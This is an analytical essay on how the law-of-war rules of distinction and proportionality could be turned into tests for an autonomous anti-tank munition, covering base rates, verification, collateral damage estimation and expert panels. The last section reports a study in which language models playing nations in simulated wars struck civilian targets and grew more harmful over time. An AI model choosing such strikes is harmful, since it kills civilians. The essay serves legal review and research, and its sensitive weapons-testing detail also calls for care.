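Suppose staff officers write, "The munition shall reject unknown objects 90% of the time." The test result depends on which unknown objects the testers choose, although the requirement looks as testable as the 40 minutes of flight. Say the munition rejects 99% of unfamiliar buildings and 60% of unfamiliar farm machines. If nine in ten test objects are buildings and the rest are farm machines, it rejects 95% and passes, but if only half are buildings, the same munition rejects 79.5% and fails.

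The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, untestable or poorly defined. Its February predecessor asks testers to make sure that a requirement is testable in principle and allows a workable test programme. The 90% requirement cannot be tested until somebody specifies the unknown objects and their proportions.

A sceptic could object that this defeats the purpose:

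1. A test needs examples of unknown objects.
2. Once testers have chosen an object, it is no longer unknown.
3. So no test can show how the munition will treat objects that are really unknown.

The second step confuses objects the testers don't know about with objects missing from the training data. Everyone in the valley knows what a harvester looks like, and it is a problem for the recogniser only because the training data contain none. Testing the recogniser on a harvester does not change its frozen weights, so testers can measure how the munition responds to objects it was not trained on. The sceptic is right, though, that such tests give no failure rate for objects nobody thought of, because nobody sampled them.

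One way to make the sample more informative is to hold out whole classes from training, as the experiments above do. This shows how well a training method handles gaps in the data, but the army will field a different network from the one tested, since it will want to train the final version on all the data. The held-out classes also come from the same archive, and often the same cameras, as the training classes, so they are less varied than the objects in a real valley.

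The number of object types tested matters more than the number of pictures. A thousand pictures of three held-out vehicle types reveal a lot about those three but little about a fourth. If testers draw 30 types at random from a long list and the munition handles all of them acceptably, they can use the 3/*n* rule to conclude with 95% confidence that it mishandles at most about 10% of the types on the list. This bound doesn't apply to types missing from the list.

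An independent team can choose the unknown objects and keep them secret so that developers can't prepare for them. The team needs records of everything the network was trained on, including any general image collection used for pretraining. Otherwise it may choose objects the network has already seen. It also needs new objects for each round, because once developers learn that harvesters cause trouble, they will add them to the archive.

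The team can concentrate on objects that resemble targets. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) gives evidence for this from a different field, software that identifies which AI image generator made a picture. The software was trained on 17 generators and tested on whether it could reject 10 others. It was worst at rejecting modified versions of the generators it was trained on, and it largely failed to reject Midjourney 6 after training on Midjourney 7. For the munition, the equivalent might be a civilian lorry built on a military chassis.

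A munition that rejects the closest look-alikes may still accept less similar objects. In Inkawhich's results for ordinary training, the network separated the held-out vehicles from the known ones far better than it separated noise or digits from them. Testers should therefore include some objects that look nothing like a target, and have people judge the resemblance, because a ranking based on the network's own features would share its blind spots.

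Finally, the army can claim only what it sampled. A better requirement might read: "In daylight, from 300 to 800 metres away, the munition shall report as armoured at most 2% of the vehicles of each of 40 civilian types. An independent team shall select the types from those in use in the region and withhold them from the developers." Because the limit applies to each type separately, good results on cars cannot hide bad ones on harvesters. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 150 independent scenes without an error for each type, or 6,000 in all. That is expensive, but the army can work out the cost and decide whether to pay it.

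### Thirty farm machines

Suppose the munition met its original requirement by reporting 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles, or 2%, as armoured. At harvest time, 30 combine harvesters arrive in a valley with 1,000 vehicles like those in the test. The recogniser labels 12 of the 30 harvesters (40%) as armoured. It now reports 32 of 1,030 civilian vehicles, or 3.1%, as armoured. The harvesters make up less than 3% of the traffic but account for more than a third of the false reports.

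The test result was correct for the vehicles in the test. Its mistake was to treat them as representative of the valley all year round. (How many of the munition's reports are then real targets also depends on how many tanks are present.)

A single look at each of the 30 harvesters produces 12 false reports, but a circling munition looks many times. If each of five looks independently has a 40% chance of producing a false report, the chance of at least one is 92% (1 − 0.6^5), and the munition will report about 28 of the 30. If the errors instead come from 12 harvesters whose unloading pipes stay extended, the total remains 12 however many times the munition looks. Testers need to film whole passes over each machine to find out which case is closer to the truth.

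Adding a rejection step reduces false reports, but it also lowers the detection rate. Suppose its threshold accepts 95% of known vehicles and half of the 12 harvesters. False reports of harvesters drop to six. But the munition previously detected 180 of 200 tanks and other armoured vehicles, and it now rejects nine of those 180. Its detection rate falls from 90% to 85.5%, below the requirement. The engineers could lower the decision threshold to recover the lost detections, but the munition would then report more buses.

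Training on pictures of harvesters might solve the problem for harvesters, but it would not for the road-building machines that arrive the following spring.

### Radar warning receivers and their libraries

Armed forces had to deal with unknown objects long before they used neural networks. A radar warning receiver warns an aircraft's crew that a radar is tracking them and identifies the kind of radar. In a simple design, the receiver measures a few properties of the signal, such as its frequency and the number of pulses per second, and compares them with a threat library, in which each entry gives a range for each property. If a signal matches no entry, the receiver can display it as unknown.

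Suppose the library lists a missile-guidance radar at 9.0 to 9.4 gigahertz with 1,800 to 2,200 pulses per second. If a new radar transmits at 9.8 gigahertz, the receiver reports an unknown signal. If it transmits at 9.2 gigahertz with 2,000 pulses per second, the receiver wrongly identifies it as the missile-guidance radar, with no sign of uncertainty. New radars that resemble known ones are therefore a problem for both systems, and so is the choice of limits. Wider limits recognise more known radars whose settings have drifted, but they also accept more unknown ones. The enemy can exploit gaps in either system, for instance by keeping some radar settings secret until war begins.

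However, engineers can read the library to work out how the receiver will classify any signal without testing it, and intelligence officers can list the known radars that have no entry. Testers can also cover the possible inputs much more thoroughly than they could for a camera, since no machine could run through every image a camera might produce. Three signal properties with 100 steps each give a million combinations, which a signal generator can run through automatically.

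Unlike retraining a neural network, adding a radar to the library leaves the other entries unchanged, but engineers must check whether the new ranges overlap with existing ones.

When the receiver reports "unknown", the crew still learn that a radar is present and from which direction, and they can turn away or jam it as a precaution. A munition that reports an unknown object must either pass the decision to an operator or leave the object alone. If its radio link is jammed, it can only leave the object alone, so an enemy who knows this has a reason to make tanks look unfamiliar.

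## Turning the rule of distinction into a test

Even a recogniser that detected every tank and rejected every harvester could lead the munition to attack people or vehicles the law protects. Some armies build ambulances on the same hull as their troop carriers, and a tank's crew may be trying to surrender. Distinction depends on how a vehicle is being used and what its crew is doing, as well as on its type.

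### What the treaty requires

Under the basic rule in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives.

Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon that cannot be directed at one.

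Article 52 sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature, and a school can meet it by its use if soldiers turn it into a barracks. When attackers doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, they must presume that it is not. Article 50 contains a similar presumption for people.

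Under Article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that they are attacking military objectives. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that this duty is also customary law, so it binds states outside the treaty. The duty concerns conduct rather than results. The diplomats who drafted the article rejected an absolute duty to identify targets correctly because they thought it unrealistic. Counting wrong strikes therefore can't settle whether an army complied, since a commander who took every feasible step and still hit a bus has not necessarily broken the rule, and one who took no steps may have broken it even if the target turned out to be a tank.

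### Vehicle type, context and conduct

Some of the facts that matter are visible to a camera and others are not, so testers need different methods for them.

| Legally relevant fact | Example | What testers could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Type of vehicle | A tank, a bus or an armoured ambulance | Detection and false alarm rates on vehicles of known type |
| Context: use, location or purpose | A bus that is carrying soldiers | How old the information about its use is, and how quickly a correction reaches the munition |
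| Conduct of the people in or near it | A tank crew waving a white flag | How often the munition recognises a staged signal and breaks off in time |

Vehicle type is the easiest to test on a range, but testers need to include protected vehicles that look military. Suppose an ambulance carries a red cross one metre wide, and each pixel of the munition's camera covers 20 centimetres at 800 metres. The cross is then five pixels wide, and mud could hide it completely. Testers can measure the distance at which the emblem becomes recognisable and compare it with the distance at which the munition commits to its dive.

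Context is harder because it can change while the image stays the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian use before the strike. Training on more pictures of buses would not help. Testers can instead check the flow of information, for example by changing a staged bus's status in the headquarters database and timing how long the munition continues to treat it as a target. If the enemy is jamming the radio link, the correction will not arrive.

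For this reason, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, recommends restricting these weapons to objects that are military by nature. The invented munition would comply because it attacks only armoured fighting vehicles. The restriction greatly reduces the problem of context but does not remove it. Destroying a burnt-out tank may offer no military advantage, and a captured tank may belong to the side using the munition.

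The protocol also protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that a weapon can spare surrendering soldiers without inferring what they are thinking, because they must make their intention clear through recognised actions such as raising their hands or a white flag. He says that machines can reliably recognise these actions. Testers could check the munition by staging 300 varied surrenders. If it broke off the attack every time, the 3/*n* rule would put its failure rate below about 1%. The testers would also have to vary the timing, because no weapon can respond to a flag that appears a tenth of a second before impact.

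Wounds can be hard to see, especially inside a tank. According to Wood, the law takes into account what an attacker can know. An infantryman clearing a trench can see that an enemy is helpless, but a pilot may not be able to, so the law doesn't demand the same of both. Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons, which partly prevents an army from using this allowance to reduce its duties by buying worse cameras.

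Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities may be the hardest fact to test. Testers can stage a clear case, such as a man in civilian clothes firing a rocket, but lawyers disagree about borderline cases, so testers have no reliable ground truth to score the munition against.

### How many selections are correct

Even for vehicle type, a good test score can be misleading. Suppose an improved munition detects 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly reports 1% of civilian ones. It searches a valley with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them armoured, and examines each vehicle once. On average it reports 19 of the armoured vehicles and 9.8 of the 980 civilian ones, so about 66% of its selections are correct (19 ÷ 28.8). In a second valley, where only 5 of 2,000 vehicles are armoured, it reports on average 4.75 armoured vehicles and 19.95 civilian ones, so only about 19% of its selections are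 correct.

In general,

share of correct selections = *qd* / ( *qd* + (1 − *q*)*f* )

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false alarm rate and *q* is the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects the munition examines. The table adds the three thresholds from the original munition's test.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Correct selections, 20 armoured among 1,000 | Correct selections, 5 armoured among 2,000 |
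|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 8% | 20% | 3% |
| 90% | 2% | 48% | 10% |
| 95% | 1% | 66% | 19% |
| 70% | 0.3% | 83% | 37% |

The range test used 200 armoured and 1,000 civilian vehicles. With that mixture, the improved munition would select 190 armoured vehicles and 10 civilian ones. Its maker could truthfully advertise that 95% of its selections were correct, although most of its selections in the second valley would be civilian vehicles.

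The base rate also falls as the attack succeeds. If earlier munitions destroy 15 of the 20 armoured vehicles in the first valley and the civilian traffic stays the same, the share of correct selections drops from 66% to 33%. The last munitions launched are therefore the most likely to hit a civilian vehicle.

A better recogniser would help, but to make 95% of its selections correct in the second valley without missing more tanks, the munition would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 8,000. Showing this rate with 95% confidence would take about 24,000 independent trials without a false alarm.

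A test score alone therefore cannot show that using the munition complies with the rule of distinction. The army also needs an estimate of the traffic where and when it plans to attack, which testers can't get from the munition.

### Lawful weapons and lawful uses

Wood reaches a compatible conclusion from the law, arguing that distinction mainly regulates how weapons are used, not the weapons themselves. In a war between regular armies, telling a tank from a civilian vehicle is mostly object recognition. An autonomous anti-tank weapon might mistake construction vehicles for tanks, but in his view this makes only some of its uses unlawful. Even an attack near construction vehicles could be lawful if destroying the tanks is vital, no more discriminating weapon is available and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage.

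The base-rate calculation supports much of this. In a desert with no civilian traffic, the munition can't select a civilian vehicle, however high its false alarm rate. But the law also restricts weapons as such, since Article 51 covers those that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) interprets the related customary ban strictly, as requiring that a weapon be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances of use. On this interpretation, a weapon fails if its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output.

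How this applies to the munition depends on what "predict" means. Testers cannot predict its recogniser's individual outputs, but they can estimate how often the recogniser will be wrong in conditions they have sampled. The ICRC doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of complex swarms whose behaviour people can describe only with probabilities. That doubt is more convincing for a weapon whose error rates nobody can establish for the conditions in which it will be used. Extending it to every weapon with statistical performance would also rule out artillery, whose shells scatter.

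Wood's argument about construction vehicles also depends on treating the munition's whole flight as a single attack, because he weighs the risk of striking one of these vehicles against the value of destroying the tanks. The ICRC instead treats each selection and engagement of a target as an attack. On that view, a dive on an excavator is an attack on a civilian object, and the value of destroying tanks can't be weighed against it. Lawyers have not settled which view is right. The first calls for a test of the expected results of a whole mission, and the second for a test of the share of individual selections that are correct.

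### When people must verify the target

Lawyers also disagree about when the duty to verify ends. Sari divides verification into four components. The table applies them to the munition.

| Component | What happens | Who does it | What testers could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Scouts report on the valley, and the camera films vehicles | People and the munition | How many vehicles each of them misses |
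| Reliability assessment | Staff check how old the reports are, and the software compares each score with the threshold | People and the munition | How often vehicles with a given score are really armoured |
| Legal characterisation | Commanders and their lawyers decide that enemy armoured vehicles are military objectives | People, before launch | Whether staff made and recorded the decision using current intelligence |
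| Individuation | The software determines that this vehicle is one of them, and tracks it until impact | The munition | How often it dives on a different vehicle from the one it selected |

Sari argues that people cannot complete the duty when they activate an autonomous weapon:

1. Article 57 requires attackers to verify the particular objects they will attack, not just a category of objects.
2. When people launch an autonomous weapon, it has not yet selected a particular object.
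3. So part of the verification must happen after launch, and the weapon has to do it unless people step in.

The ICRC takes nearly the opposite position. It accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but says that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. Since an autonomous weapon acts without further human intervention, people must make this judgement when they activate it, for "any and all possible strikes" over the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC recognises that they can do this only under strict limits on targets, area, time and surroundings.

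According to Sari, this leaves the ICRC with a dilemma. If the law reserves every legal assessment for people, and one of them can be made only after launch, then all autonomous weapons are unlawful, which the ICRC does not believe. The alternative is to accept that machines may perform some of the assessment, and Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that forbids this. A munition that does not attack when its score is too low applies the presumption in case of doubt, if people have set a reasonable threshold.

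The ICRC could answer that if an army has sealed off a valley and knows that every vehicle in it is an enemy tank, people can judge all the possible strikes before launch, and it doesn't matter which tank the munition hits. Sari's second step remains true, but the missing identification no longer affects whether the strike is lawful. This answer gets weaker with every civilian vehicle that might enter the valley. In ordinary traffic, Sari's description is more accurate, because the munition itself classifies the object in front of it as a tank or a bus.

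Weapons differ in how much depends on that decision. Sari compares two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons. The Harpy, a loitering munition, listens for radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives on a match. The signal that triggers the attack also defines the target as a hostile radar. The other, modelled on the SPICE-250 guided bomb, searches for several types of target using learned visual features. These features are only proxies for the legally relevant facts, so the weapon's reliability depends on how closely the features correspond to those facts. The invented munition is of this second kind. If it had learned to recognise snow instead of tanks, it could attack a bus in winter even though people had correctly decided before launch that tanks were lawful targets.

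### The Minab school strike

Verification can also fail long before a weapon is launched. On 28 February 2026, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran. A congressional letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites reports that the strike killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT.

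The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Just Security. In March, a US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial military investigation pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, summarises reports that the coordinates came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data in which the school was labelled a military objective. Staff apparently had not rechecked the data sufficiently against newer images.

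It is less clear whether software contributed. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but there is no published finding that they were. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained such alerts (relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). If the sources are right, the alerts worked and people overrode them.

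According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold the full investigation until after the November midterm elections. A later news search found no release, so the strike is not evidence that a learned weapons function failed to tell a school from a naval base.

The case suggests that testing the weapon is not enough. If the published accounts are right, the missile hit the place people had chosen, and an accuracy test would count that as a success. The error lay in what Sari calls reliability assessment. Testers could examine this step by planting outdated records, such as one that lists a clinic as the barracks it used to be, in a practice target database. They would then count how many of these records ordinary staff approve when working at wartime speed.

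### What engineers can give a legal review

Lawyers conducting an Article 36 review rarely have the training to judge such tests alone. In *New Capabilities in Warfare*, Backstrom and Henderson (2012) argue that lawyers, engineers and operators should review complex weapons together. Developers need to know the legal rules that apply to the weapon, and lawyers need to know how troops will use it so that they can turn its technical weaknesses into practical guidelines.

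The ICRC's list of what a weapon's performance depends on gives a rough division of this work between lawyers and engineers. Lawyers must decide whether the target profile, the description of what the weapon searches for, covers only military objectives. Engineers can measure how accurately the sensor detects the features in that profile, how reliably the software and fuse respond, and how close to the selected object the weapon strikes. For a learned recogniser, they should also report the rates for each type of terrain and weather, with the statistical uncertainty of each, and list the civilian vehicles they tested.

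Suppose the lawyers decide that at least 90% of the munition's selections must be correct. With 95% detection and 1% false alarms, the engineers can calculate that this holds only if there are no more than about ten civilian vehicles for each armoured one. The guideline for commanders could then say, "Do not launch if scouts count more than ten civilian vehicles per armoured vehicle." Troops can follow this rule, but they couldn't act on a false alarm rate alone. In practice the lawyers would want a limit below ten, since scouts miscount and traffic changes.

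### Is there a lawful error rate?

The 90% in that example is invented because the law contains no such number. Sari shows that existing standards differ widely. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol says that attackers with even slight doubt must seek more information. Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and the United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks the search for a fixed threshold is a mistake, since the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk of misidentification.

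Norway's standard is the easiest to express as a number, and it applies to each target. If it means more than 50%, the improved munition meets it on average in the first valley, where 66% of its selections are correct, but not in the second. Even in the first valley, individual selections can fall short. Suppose scores just above the threshold are ten times as common among armoured vehicles as among civilian ones. Civilian vehicles outnumber armoured ones there by 49 to 1, so a vehicle with such a score has only a 17% chance of being armoured (10 ÷ 59). To meet the standard for every target, the army would have to raise the threshold and adjust it to the local traffic.

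A new treaty is unlikely to set a figure soon. According to the ICRC, the draft text before the UN talks in August required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC supported this wording but did not propose a number. In November, a review conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status.

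The law also does not require a weapon to perform as well as a person. Wood suggests comparing a machine that recognises uniforms with a soldier in a similar situation, but an army would still have to specify the soldiers and the conditions. The comparison with people has more legal force under the duty to do everything "feasible" to verify a target. Sari argues that this duty requires people to take part if they can verify the target with more confidence than the machine and nothing else makes their involvement impractical.

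Testers can measure how much an operator's review would improve target selection. Suppose the operator reviews every vehicle the improved munition selects, and rejects 80% of the civilian ones and 5% of the armoured ones. The share of correct selections rises from 66% to 90% in the first valley, and from 19% to 53% in the second. The gain will be smaller if the operator sees only the munition's own pictures and makes the same mistakes. The review also takes time, during which a tank may escape, and requires a radio link that the enemy may jam. An army that wants to leave the operator out should therefore test the munition with and without one, to find out how many wrongly selected vehicles the operator would spare.

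## Turning the rule of proportionality into a test

Suppose the munition correctly identifies an enemy tank parked beside a bakery, where people are queuing for bread. The tank is a lawful target, so the rule of distinction permits the attack. Proportionality may still forbid it because of the harm to the people in the queue.

### What the rule compares

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Heavy civilian harm need not be excessive if the advantage is very large, and a single death can be excessive if the attack gains almost nothing.

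The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the rule applies to the decision, not its result. In the Galić case in 2003, judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected.

A strike in Mosul, Iraq, shows how far the harm from an attack can exceed what was expected. According to Defense Daily, an American aircraft bombed a building in March 2017 to kill two snipers. The bomb also set off explosives that the Islamic State group had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. Defense Daily argues that the protocol would not make this strike illegal. Whether that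 is right depends on what the attackers could reasonably have found out. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and accounts conflict on whether the attackers had information pointing to a high risk.

The duty continues after launch, because Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The munition may circle for half an hour before it dives, and the queue at the bakery may form in that time.

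A proportionality judgement has three parts, and testers can check them to very different degrees.

| Part | At the bakery | What testers can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of civilian harm | About three people would die | Warhead trials and the results of past strikes |
| Estimate of military advantage | Infantry could cross a bridge that the tank now blocks | Rarely anything |
| Judgement of excess | Three deaths are, or are not, too many for the bridge | No agreed answer |

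Military advantage is hard to score because it is a difference between two courses of events, and only one of them happens. Infantry who cross the bridge an hour after the strike might have crossed without it. Testers could replay a war game with and without the strike, but the result would depend on the game's model of the battle.

People also disagree about which advantage counts. In *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, Bohrer and Osiel distinguish proportionality judgements at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. Destroying the tank might save a platoon an hour or open the road for a whole offensive. The ICRC devoted a full session of an expert meeting to the meaning of "concrete", "direct" and "military".

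### Estimating civilian harm

Armed forces have methods for the first part. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) set out the American one, which a newer, classified version has since replaced. An analyst works through up to five levels:

1. Draw a zone around the target wide enough for the effects of almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory, and look for civilians and protected objects inside it.
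2. If there are any, redraw the zone for precision-guided weapons.
3. If any remain inside, redraw it for the particular weapon and fuse.
4. If any still remain, assume further restrictions, such as a fuse that detonates the warhead underground or inside the target building.
5. If that is not enough, estimate how many civilians the attack would kill or injure.

The analyst stops at the first level where the zone is clear. In the first three levels, the zone ends where a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of serious wounds.

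The radius also allows for error. If 90% of weapons land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and analysts know the target's position to within 8 metres with the same confidence, the method combines the two as

√(6² + 8²) = 10 metres

and takes the effects of the warhead into account as well. At the fifth level, analysts use tables of population density. In simplified form, if the bakery usually holds 12 people by day and 2 at night, and the blast would kill or injure half of them, the estimate is 6 by day and 1 at night. An attacker who can wait for dark may therefore avoid most of the harm.

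The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned commanders not to treat these values as "ground truth". The method assumes that the weapon works as designed and that the target has been correctly identified, although according to a footnote, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. It leaves out secondary explosions, such as the one in Mosul, and passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, such as people in cars.

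In the first valley of the earlier example, about 34% of the improved munition's selections were civilian vehicles. If each vehicle carries three people and a dive kills them all, the munition kills about one civilian per dive on average, not counting bystanders. Lawyers disagree about whether to weigh such mistaken selections under proportionality, but a commander who leaves them out will expect far too little harm.

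### Scoring the estimates against outcomes

One strike can't show whether an estimate was good. If analysts predict two deaths and four people die, the estimation method may be poor or the attackers may have been unlucky. Testers can compare total predicted and actual deaths over many strikes. If analysts predicted 100 deaths across 50 strikes and 180 people died, the method probably underestimates deaths.

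The US military appears to have made little use of this check. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later investigated strikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that nobody compares anticipated deaths with actual ones, because ground investigations stopped in 2015. A Pentagon spokesman said it was generally impractical to isolate how much a particular estimation tool reduces casualties. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA disagreed, saying that differences between predicted and actual harm made such statistics necessary. Lewis has the better argument, because analysts can check a tool's accuracy by comparing its predictions with the results, without knowing how many people would have died had the tool not been used.

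The results are hard to collect, however, and approved strikes are a biased sample. Suppose each of 100 proposed strikes would kill four people on average. Analysts estimate two deaths for half of them and six for the other half, so their estimates are right on average. If commanders approve only strikes with estimates below five, the 50 strikes estimated at two deaths go ahead and kill an average of four people each, twice the prediction. A casualty limit therefore tends to let through strikes whose harm analysts have underestimated, and testers who see only those strikes can't tell this effect from a general bias in the estimation method.

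### Why a casualty limit is not the legal rule

For years, US commanders worked under a non-combatant casualty cutoff value (NCV). If a strike's estimated civilian casualties exceeded this number, the commander needed a higher authority's approval. According to Defense Daily, the limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. The Pentagon stopped using NCVs in 2018, and its spokesman said it had found them neither effective nor useful.

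A limit like this is easy to test. If the munition may not dive when it counts more than two people within 30 metres of a tank, testers can stage scenes with mannequins and count the violations. (People inside the bakery are invisible to the camera, so the munition would need an assumed number for every building.)

But the limit leaves out military advantage, which is half of the legal comparison. With a limit of five, an attack that kills four people to destroy one empty army lorry is within the limit, although it may well be excessive. It may also be lawful to exceed the limit, for example by killing eight people to destroy a launcher about to fire on a city. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore listed the question of excess separately from the casualty estimate, and stated that the method did not change a commander's legal rights or obligations.

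In practice the American limit affected who approved a strike more than whether it went ahead. Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that he would wake General Lloyd Austin at night to request an NCV of 15, and that Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. Gersten thought a fixed number did not account for the confusion and time pressure of war. Chris Woods of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, replied that lower limits lead to better outcomes for civilians because they force distant commanders to think about the people on the ground. David Deptula, a retired general, objected that a limit of zero is stricter than the law and prolongs wars.

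A munition with a jammed radio can't ask a senior commander to approve a strike, so the civilian casualty threshold would become an absolute limit. Commanders would have to set it low enough to be right for the least valuable target they had authorised. The munition would then forgo some lawful attacks on more valuable targets, and an enemy who knew the limit could protect tanks by parking them near civilians.

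### Expert panels as the test oracle

To test the judgement of whether harm is excessive itself, an army might ask a panel of officers and lawyers to judge a set of scenarios and treat the majority answer as correct. This would work if competent people mostly agreed.

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts' judgments about legitimate harm to civilians converge, respond to relevant factors and resist bias. The participants were 289 scholars of the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. They all read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

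In one study, scholars and officers understood the principle of proportionality in the abstract and responded to the relevant factors as they should, while lay people did worse on this measure. But neither group of experts reached reasonable agreement on the answers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that somebody would have to supply a coefficient to convert military value into a permitted number of deaths, and that the experts could not.

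When qualified officers disagree about whether a strike is lawful, a small panel's verdict depends on which officers are drawn. Suppose 60% of them would call the strike lawful. A random panel of five would find it lawful about 68% of the time, and two such panels would contradict each other about 43% of the time. A panel of 101 would find it lawful about 98% of the time, but it would only measure majority opinion among those officers more precisely. A panel of another country's officers might reach the opposite verdict.

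Two scenarios are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and a search found no later replication. Some of the disagreement might also come from the format. Just Security published a reply to three lawyers who had objected that a different survey on proportionality used scenarios that lacked context, asked about the consequences of attacks instead of the expectations beforehand, and questioned lay people. De Wijze and colleagues avoided the last problem by including experts. The lack of context is harder to avoid, since two officers who read the same short description may imagine different battles. A fuller description might bring their answers closer, but it would not supply the missing coefficient.

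*In Bello Proportionality*, a 2022 follow-up by three members of the team, goes further, arguing that the disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. The result still gives testers two useful partial oracles.

One test uses extreme cases. If every member of several different panels rejects destroying a full apartment block to kill one sentry, a system that recommends the attack fails the test. Testers should not tell the panels how any real case ended, because people may judge a decision more harshly if they know it turned out badly. *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (2019) examined whether this bias affects judgements of proportionality.

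The other is consistency between related cases, called a metamorphic relation. People who disagree about whether three deaths are too many for the bridge can still agree that six would be worse. If a system rejects the strike at three expected deaths, it should also reject the same strike at six. If it rejects the strike when the tank blocks the only bridge, it should also reject it when there is a second bridge, though a system that accepts the strike in the first case may reject it in the second. These tests need no coefficient, but they would not catch a system that consistently gives civilian lives almost no weight.

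### Language models in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests language models by the harm they choose to cause. Drinkall ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 with each of three models. In each simulation, six copies of one model each played an unnamed nation for 14 turns. Each copy could choose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes, five each on military, civilian and dual-use targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and the military. The other actions included messages, cyber operations and steps to calm the crisis.

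Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty value based on three real attacks of the same kind. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. He then calculated four measures:

- the average number of civilian targets struck per simulation
- the average number of dual-use targets struck per simulation
- the average casualty value of all those strikes
- the highest casualty value in each simulation, averaged over simulations

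The table gives the main results. The last two columns show how the average casualty value changed during the simulations.

| Model | Civilian targets struck | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use targets struck | Casualty value, turns 1–4 | Casualty value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
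| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models struck civilian targets and chose more harmful strikes late in the simulations. Llama 3.1 had the highest average for its worst strikes. Only the gap between Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 in the number of civilian targets struck was statistically reliable for that measure. Moving the conflict between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East made little difference to most measures.

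Drinkall does not claim to measure the models against objectively correct responses, and he acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. The study had no human comparison group. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results are more useful for showing how the method works than for judging current systems.

The measures are also of little use for testing proportionality. None includes military advantage, so striking a railway station counts as 30 whether the station is idle or full of tanks. A strike on a hospital in normal use already violates distinction, however few people it kills. Strikes on military targets, where proportionality applies most directly, have no casualty value, so an attack on an airbase next to a town adds nothing to the score.

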